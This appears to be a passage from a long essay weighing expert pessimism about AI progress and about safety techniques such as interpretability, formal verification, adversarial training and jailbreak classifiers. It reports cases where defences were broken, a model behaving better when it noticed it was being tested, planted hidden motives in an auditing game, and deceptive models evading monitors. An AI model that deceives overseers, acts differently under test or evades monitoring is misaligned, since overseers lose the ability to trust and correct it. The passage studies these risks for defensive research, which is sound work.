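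Forecasters have since become more optimistic. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that, over the nine months to spring 2026, panellists raised their expectations of AI's impact. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. A long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest they were reacting too slowly, though three or four revisions are too few to be sure.

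### Scoring one critic

Marcus has made so many predictions that other people have tried to score them. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts and judge each one against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt found that, where there was evidence to check, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and that he did best when criticising specific technical faults.

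In a Hacker News discussion displayed on Frontpage, Goldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57% of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and contradicted 41% of his 63 claims about a financial bubble. The weakest claims were that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was hitting a wall. Goldblatt says Marcus made these claims more often even as contrary evidence accumulated.

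No person checked the verdicts, and the scores quoted here came with no record of the evidence for each claim. One reader noticed that the claims counted as supported included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Counting claims also gives repeated predictions too much weight, since 120 statements that language models hallucinate are closer to one prediction than to 120. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of whether Marcus is right about the limits of scaling.

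A smaller dispute shows how much a forecaster's score depends on who does the scoring. Marcus made seven predictions for 2024 and said all seven had come true. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gave them 3.25 out of 7, though he thought someone could argue for four or even five. He gave Marcus full marks for predicting price wars and the lack of a robust solution to hallucination. Marcus had also predicted between seven and ten models as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Habryka counted more than 20 and gave that prediction 0.35.

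Habryka and Marcus disagreed most about Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka gave it zero because 2024 brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as the test when almost everyone thought it was imminent, and that it had not appeared. He had a point, because in January 2024 one prediction market gave a 76% chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025. Full credit would raise Marcus's score to 4.25. But anyone who planned for a quiet year because of the words "no massive advance" would have been badly misled.

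### Tasks and approaches

Claims that a language model can't do a particular task have a poor record. Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, points out that later models quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

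Marcus's claim about the approach is different. He accepted that each new version of GPT was more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no sign that it had gained a proper model of the world. An approach can keep improving and still fall short, so the mathematical results don't refute him or the 76% of AAAI respondents.

The pessimists' view loses some of its support when language models succeed at tasks they used to fail, because those failures were supposed to be evidence that something essential was missing. If a critic says that a task requires real understanding and a language model then does it, either the model has some understanding or the task never required it. In both cases the critic needs new evidence. A critic who abandons each failed example but remains equally confident in the general claim is no longer really testing it.

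In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus cites the AAAI survey and says of the researchers who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, "They were right." Language models are still improving, so the case is undecided, and it would be premature to count it as either a success or a failure for the doubters.

### What counts as the current approach?

The answer depends partly on which methods count as current. In early 2025 Todd listed four sources of progress: training ever larger models to predict text, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to work on each answer, and turning models into agents by connecting them to tools and letting them act over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

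If "current approaches" means only larger models that predict text, the majority may well be right, but that would matter little because developers have already combined that method with the other three. If the phrase covers any system with a language model at its centre, the claim is much bolder, and the past two years of progress count against it.

People disagree about how much recent AI systems differ from earlier language models. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes reasoning models as still based on language models, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning". Marcus sees a bigger difference. PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI news, describes a post in which he called Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code a major advance because it includes symbolic techniques. On that view, the success of agents supports the approach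 he has long recommended.

For the AAAI survey, a reasonable rule is to count every method that leading systems were already using when the report came out in March 2025. That includes reinforcement learning and agents with tools, but not learning methods invented later. Marcus's claim about "pure scaling" was narrower, so it should be scored separately. Agents don't refute it, but an investor who took it to mean that systems containing language models would soon stop improving would have been wrong.

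The AAAI majority could also be right about the approach even if AGI arrives soon. AI systems already help with AI research, and they might help find the method that replaces them. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If language models produced a successor that reached AGI in 2029, the majority would still have been right about the approach, so the survey result doesn't imply that AGI is decades away.

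### Symbolic systems and world models

Hand-written symbolic systems are now much less popular than language models. Cyc's failure showed that there is a strong case against them as a route to common sense, but dismissing all symbolic methods would already be wrong. AAAI's report describes how they are regularly used to check hardware and software, make plans, and allocate resources.

Many researchers think AI will need both neural networks and symbolic methods. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Cyc's failure doesn't rule out such a mixture. One of its main obstacles was the amount of work needed to write rules by hand. Language models, a complement Cyc lacked, can now write rules and programs with little human effort. But this may help language models more than symbolic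 AI. If a neural network decides what to write and a simple program only checks it, people will disagree about whether half of the system is symbolic.

LeCun's alternative is to build world models, systems that learn to predict what will happen next in their surroundings, including the results of their own actions. His version converts a scene into a simpler internal description and predicts how that will change, without trying to predict every detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A robot could then compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned in this way from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple tasks such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere.

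That is measurable progress on the problem LeCun says matters most, but it is a long way from general intelligence. World models are too new to have stalled, so their supporters can't cite the revival of neural networks as a precedent. LeCun's criticism of language models and his hopes for world models are separate claims, and both could be wrong. Researchers once preferred zinc selenide to gallium nitride because they knew less about zinc selenide's faults. World models may also have serious faults that will appear only when people try to use them for as many tasks as they now use language models for. World models might also become part of larger systems that include language models, which would make it hard to say which approach had succeeded.

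### Weighing the pessimism

The AAAI survey should slightly lower a forecaster's confidence in current approaches. In the same period, AI researchers expected a result in mathematics to take about thirty years, and it seems to have taken less than two. People that cautious would probably have doubted scaling whether or not it was going to work. Suppose a survey this negative had a 90% chance of occurring if current approaches will never reach AGI, and a 70% chance if they will. A forecaster who initially gave current approaches a 50% chance of reaching AGI should then lower that to about 44%. These figures are assumptions, and a forecaster who thinks the researchers have special insight into AGI should lower the estimate further.

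A specific argument can carry more weight than a poll, provided that its author says what would count against it. Yudkowsky's question to the panel, about the least impressive feat that AI would not manage within two years, is still a good way to get such an answer. These are some results that could settle the disputes:

| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods in use by March 2025 won't reach AGI | A system that uses only those methods matches experts on almost all of a broad set of tasks fixed in advance | Progress on those tasks stops for years despite much more computing power, and a new method then succeeds |
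| Language models don't understand the physical world (LeCun) | Robots controlled by language models learn unfamiliar household jobs about as quickly as people do | World models learn those jobs with far less data, while language models keep failing |
| Language models are skilled but learn inefficiently (Chollet) | They match people on new kinds of puzzle at first sight, with the same few examples | Scores collapse each time someone introduces a new kind of puzzle |
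| Performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks is drawing apart (Kapoor and colleagues) | Models improve as fast on work that people have to judge as on work that a computer can mark | The gap keeps widening after developers try to train models on open-ended work |
| Human-level reasoning must be at least half symbolic (most AAAI respondents to that question) | A neural network reasons as well as people without running code or using a proof checker | Performance falls sharply whenever researchers remove those tools |

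Some results will be hard to classify as open-ended or verifiable. Forecasting world events takes a lot of judgement, but anyone can check the answers later. AI has probably matched superforecasters on one forecasting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That narrows the gap only if forecasting counts as open-ended. Kapoor and his colleagues could avoid this problem by naming the tasks they mean before models attempt them.

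Unequal funding will also complicate any comparison between the approaches. AMI's reported $1 billion is a tiny fraction of what companies have spent on language models. If world models are still behind in 2030, that won't prove the approach could never have worked with the same funding.

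## How much weight does pessimism about AI safety techniques deserve?

Experts have also written off techniques for making AI safe, including attempts to read a neural network's internal workings (interpretability), to prove that software does what it should (formal verification), and to make models resist inputs designed to fool them (adversarial training). Forecasters have mostly been too pessimistic about what AI would soon be able to do, but that doesn't mean they have been too pessimistic about people's ability to control it.

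### Sparse autoencoders

Anyone with a neural network's weights can inspect them, but they are billions of numbers that no programmer chose. As a language model processes text, each layer also produces a long list of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious form of interpretability research, tries to explain how a network reaches its answers by working out what each part does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. He hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years.

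An early obstacle was that a single unit often responds to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls a famous unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to store than units spreads each concept over many units, so the concepts overlap.

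A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of "features" *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers hoped each remaining feature would stand for one concept a person could name.

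Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a sparse autoencoder's features against. So in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum with a threshold, like one of Rosenblatt's output units. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on prompts with different jailbreaks.

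The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single feature from the autoencoder could not fit even the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information.

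The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders. It thought they would not transform interpretability soon and plausibly never would, but added that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Its judgement carries some extra weight because the team had spent much of 2024 on the method and wanted it to work.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent successes. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them until they tried harder to find a strong alternative. Two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on this study, so its findings are not fully independent of DeepMind's. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial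 data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

### Is the whole field a dead end?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott dismissed much more than one method in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a neural network is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough to understand must leave nearly everything out. It will tend to omit rare cases, where the dangers often are.

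Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to mechanistic interpretability's poor record. One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of units involved in one task in a large language model, but those units explained less of what the model did when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning as though it will fail.

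The argument about size is a persuasive reason to doubt that a model can be explained completely, but researchers could find a particular fault without a complete explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this to some extent. They dismiss one approach to understanding models but keep the goal, and they favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has helped to develop, which looks for patterns across many units and changes them directly.

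Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, partly agrees. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he says he once believed interpretability was the only realistic way to make very reliable safeguards. A deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, so inspecting its internal workings seems safer than trusting its words. But researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure they looked everywhere. Nanda would still invest in interpretability, because its errors differ from those of tests of behaviour alone. He is also unsure what would happen if huge numbers of AI systems worked on the problem.

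By July 2025 Nanda seemed to have gone further. Robert Wiblin introduced a podcast interview with him by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". That December the DeepMind team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which called complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and recommended choosing problems where success is measurable.

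The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero, partly because the model had become better at noticing tests. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that roughly meant "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction as the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

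This result counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". However, the method resembles the kind they recommend and did not require reverse-engineering the model.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried a more direct way to interpret a model. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Training reinforced a description more strongly the closer the rebuilt activation was to the original. Kantamneni had earlier helped show the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

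The main test was a game in which the researchers gave a model a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor with the new tool identified the motive 12–15% of the time without seeing the data that had caused it. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the auditor with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time.

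The descriptions also contain many invented details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an outside test on a small model. The experimenters first trained the system on deliberately false descriptions, then trained it in the usual way to rebuild activations. It captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a system trained normally, even though 99.3% of its statements about the text were false. The end of each description usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild most of the activation.

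Anthropic's larger system made more accurate statements. They were right 64% of the time about a text's theme, but only 24% of the time about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

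Anthropic's change is best described as a narrower goal. The team hasn't dismissed complete explanation as impossible, and it still studies the basic science. Critics doubted that anyone could fully explain a model or reliably find deception in one, and nobody can yet do either, so the change isn't a revival. Whether the critics were right to dismiss complete explanation is still undecided.

Some researchers think the narrower goal is a mistake. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if people judge interpretability only by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, the research that survives will be whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The objection is fair for a scientist who wants to know how networks work, but a company about to release a model will find the score more useful.

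The older goal may have begun to revive at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Cammarata, who works there, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an image network in which almost none of the units in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of them did. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that units in language models are also predictable and easy to describe briefly.

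If this holds up, researchers gave up on reading individual units because of faults in one early network, much as many people applied *Perceptrons* to networks it did not cover. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, Goodfire has a commercial interest in it, and researchers who can describe units may still be unable to detect deception.

### Proving that software is correct

There has been more time to judge whether critics of formal verification were right. In the 1960s and 1970s, its supporters hoped programmers would prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof can cover every possible input.

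Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked this hope in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. Nobody would do that for a proof about a program, they said, because it would be very long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing. They concluded that formal proofs, "no matter how obtained", would never matter to software as much as proofs matter to mathematics.

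The critics were right that proofs about software would be long. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof that seL4, the part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do, meets its specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for some 8,700 lines of code. But nobody had to read it all, because a small program checked every step. People had to trust only the checker, the specification and some stated assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly.

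CompCert, a verified compiler developed in France, gave stronger evidence that such proofs are worth having. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and a bug in the compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs. They found no wrong translations by the verified part of CompCert in six years of computer time.

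So the three critics were wrong if they meant that a proof can't give people good reason to trust a real program. Their prediction about the importance of such proofs has held for 47 years, because programmers still test most software without proving anything about it. The amount of work a proof takes is a large part of the reason. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and at that rate a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years.

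Language models may be the complement that formal verification was missing. They can write long proofs, and a checker rejects any that contain mistakes. Researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported in 2026 that language models were making formal verification feasible on a much larger scale. The models reduce the labour that made verification so expensive, but they don't resolve the 1979 objection about specifications.

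For a neural network, that objection is much harder to answer. A mathematician can write down the requirement that changing every pixel of a picture by less than 1% never changes the network's answer, and a computer can sometimes prove that a small network meets it. But a network that labels every picture a cat would meet that requirement too. "Never help anyone make a weapon" is closer to what people want from a language model, but nobody knows how to write it as mathematics. The same paragraph about a bacterium could teach one reader biology and help another make a weapon.

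David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Researchers would build a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system affects, specify which outcomes are unacceptable, and prove that the system's actions avoid them. This could work for something like a power grid, where engineers already know the equations and the limits. It seems much less likely to work for a general assistant, because a proof can't cover anything that the model of the world leaves out.

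Verification can more easily protect the ordinary software around an AI system. A proof might show that a program confining the AI will never let it open certain files, but the proof would not stop the AI from persuading a person to open them.

### Models that resist attack

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a carefully chosen change to a picture, too small for people to see, could make a neural network misidentify it. One reason is that small changes add up. Suppose a network multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights average 0.01 in size. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the total, raises it by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

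The standard remedy, adversarial training, teaches the network on the worst examples an attacker could produce. It looks for weights *w* that minimise the average of

max *L*(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*), over all changes δ no larger than ε

where *x* is a picture, *y* is the correct answer and *L* measures the network's error. The computer searches for the most damaging small change to each picture, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered version.

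Adversarial training helped, but it required a lot of computation and often made networks worse on unaltered pictures. Researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation, and other researchers broke them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting altered pictures. A 2018 study examined nine defences accepted by one leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. A 2020 study broke thirteen more. In October 2025 *The Attacker Moves Second* broke twelve defences for language models, although attacks had almost never worked against most of them in their original tests. Carlini was an author of all four studies.

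Altogether, attackers at least partly broke 42 of the 44 defences, or 95%. This is not a base rate, because researchers chose many of the defences as targets. But the 2018 study took all the defences of a certain kind from one conference and broke seven of the nine. A sceptic who dismissed each new defence when it appeared would usually have been right.

Neural networks have become harder to fool, so a sceptic who predicted that they never would become so would have been wrong. When a standard set of small images was altered to fool them, the best networks identified fewer than half correctly in 2017 and nearly three-quarters by 2024. That progress took seven years and applies only to tiny alterations, whereas a person writing a jailbreak can change the whole prompt.

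AI companies have made more practical progress by adding separate defences around the model. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, smaller models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. In an automated test, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, four people passed all eight levels, one with a jailbreak that worked on every question. This different approach has brought the goal of preventing misuse closer, but training the model itself to resist jailbreaks remains unreliable.

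*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes another layer, in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation just after replying. Carlini, who had broken so many defences, co-wrote the paper. The method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that others missed.

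Even a 1% false positive rate creates a lot of work. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations the method would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. The stronger classifier can also be wrong, so the true share of harmful conversations caught may not be 78%.

### Why history may be a poor guide

KRAS was the same protein in 2021 as it had been in the early 1980s, so what researchers learned about it in the meantime stayed useful. AI safety researchers work on systems that developers replace every few months. For example, reading a model's written reasoning is an easy way to look for bad intentions, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A safety technique can therefore get worse without anyone making a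 mistake, and by the time a stalled technique starts working, nobody may be using the models it works on.

Success is also harder to see. Everyone could tell that Nichia's blue LED was bright, but a model that shows no sign of deception may be honest or may be hiding its deception well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that they can't check their readings of what Claude believes about being tested, because nobody can observe those beliefs directly. They can only test whether the readings change as expected when, for instance, they make a test more realistic. Measurable progress was the most promising sign of revival in the earlier cases, but researchers in this field can make progress on a measure that has little to do with the real problem, such as how well they rebuild activations.

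Many of the revived technologies had customers willing to wait. Chipmakers paid for years of work on EUV because finer circuits would make them money. A safety technique mostly protects people who aren't paying for it, so a company may fund only as much safety work as it needs to sell its product. Companies have more incentive to block jailbreaks, which can embarrass them immediately, than to find deception in future models. Governments and charities can fund research for longer, but they can also withdraw the money.

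A safety technique that revives late may be worth very little. A method for detecting deception is worth much less if it arrives after people have handed important decisions to deceptive systems. Blue LEDs, by contrast, were as useful in 1993 as they would have been in 1983, so the delay only lost a decade of use. If the median wait is 20 years, the illustrative figure used for self-healing glass, only 16% of the techniques that eventually revive would do so within five years.

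These differences mostly make pessimism more reasonable, but changes in the systems can sometimes help. Models became easier to study as they began to show interesting behaviour, and newer image networks were more readable even though nobody had designed them to be.

### Could AI speed up the research?

The best reason to give past delays less weight is that AI systems can now do some of the research. If they made research on a stalled technique four times as fast, five years would be enough for work that used to take 20. In the glass example, the chance of revival within five years would rise from 5% to 15%.

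The search for weaknesses already provides some evidence of this. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged its own success, and finding weaknesses is easier than fixing them. But a defence deserves more trust if it has withstood thousands of automated attacks than if only its inventors have tried to break it.

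AI should help most where a computer can check the result, as it can for a proof and often for a jailbreak. Interpretability is harder to speed up this way, because AIs could produce many convincing explanations of a model and somebody would still have to find out which were true. An AI doing this research might also have its own reasons to mislead people about another model.

AI also speeds up the development of more powerful AI, which leaves less time to finish safety work. If safety research and AI development both go four times as fast, twenty years of safety work fit into five years, but the systems that need it also arrive in a quarter of the time. AI improves the chances that a safety technique will be ready in time only if it speeds up that technique more than it speeds up AI development, or if developers deliberately slow down.

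### Funding a technique and relying on it

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend planning for mechanistic interpretability to fail and spending less on it. The record supports the first recommendation more than the second. As with the self-healing glass, a technique that is unlikely to work may be worth funding even if nobody should rely on it, especially when an unsafe AI system could do so much harm. Interpretability's failures alone can't show whether it gets too much money, because that also depends on what else the money could do.

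There is a better case for cutting a particular method than for dismissing safety techniques in general. The DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders fairly against simpler tools and then moved its effort elsewhere. Funders could pay for tests that a technique might fail, and set aside a little money to retry abandoned methods when the models change. Goodfire's work on individual units came from returning to an old approach in this way. Tests of jailbreak defences should include skilled attackers who know how the defence works and are paid more if they break it.

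Relying on a technique calls for a different standard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor would find such a motive 13% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive falls only to

(0.1 × 0.87) ÷ (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9) = 8.8%

A discovery would be very informative, but a clean result should provide almost no reassurance. The 10% is invented and the 13% comes from an artificial game, so the real figures could be better or worse.

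Combining defences helps if they fail in different circumstances. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their failures were independent. But attackers look for whatever gets past both, so the real figure could be as high as 20%. A monitor that reads activations may catch what one that reads text misses, as Nanda hopes, and developers can test this by measuring how many attacks get past both.

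A proof is the one kind of evidence here that people can rely on completely, but only for what it states. An operator could reasonably trust a verified program to keep an AI system away from certain files, if the hardware works and the specification lists the right files. The operator would need another reason to trust what the AI does with the files it is allowed to open.
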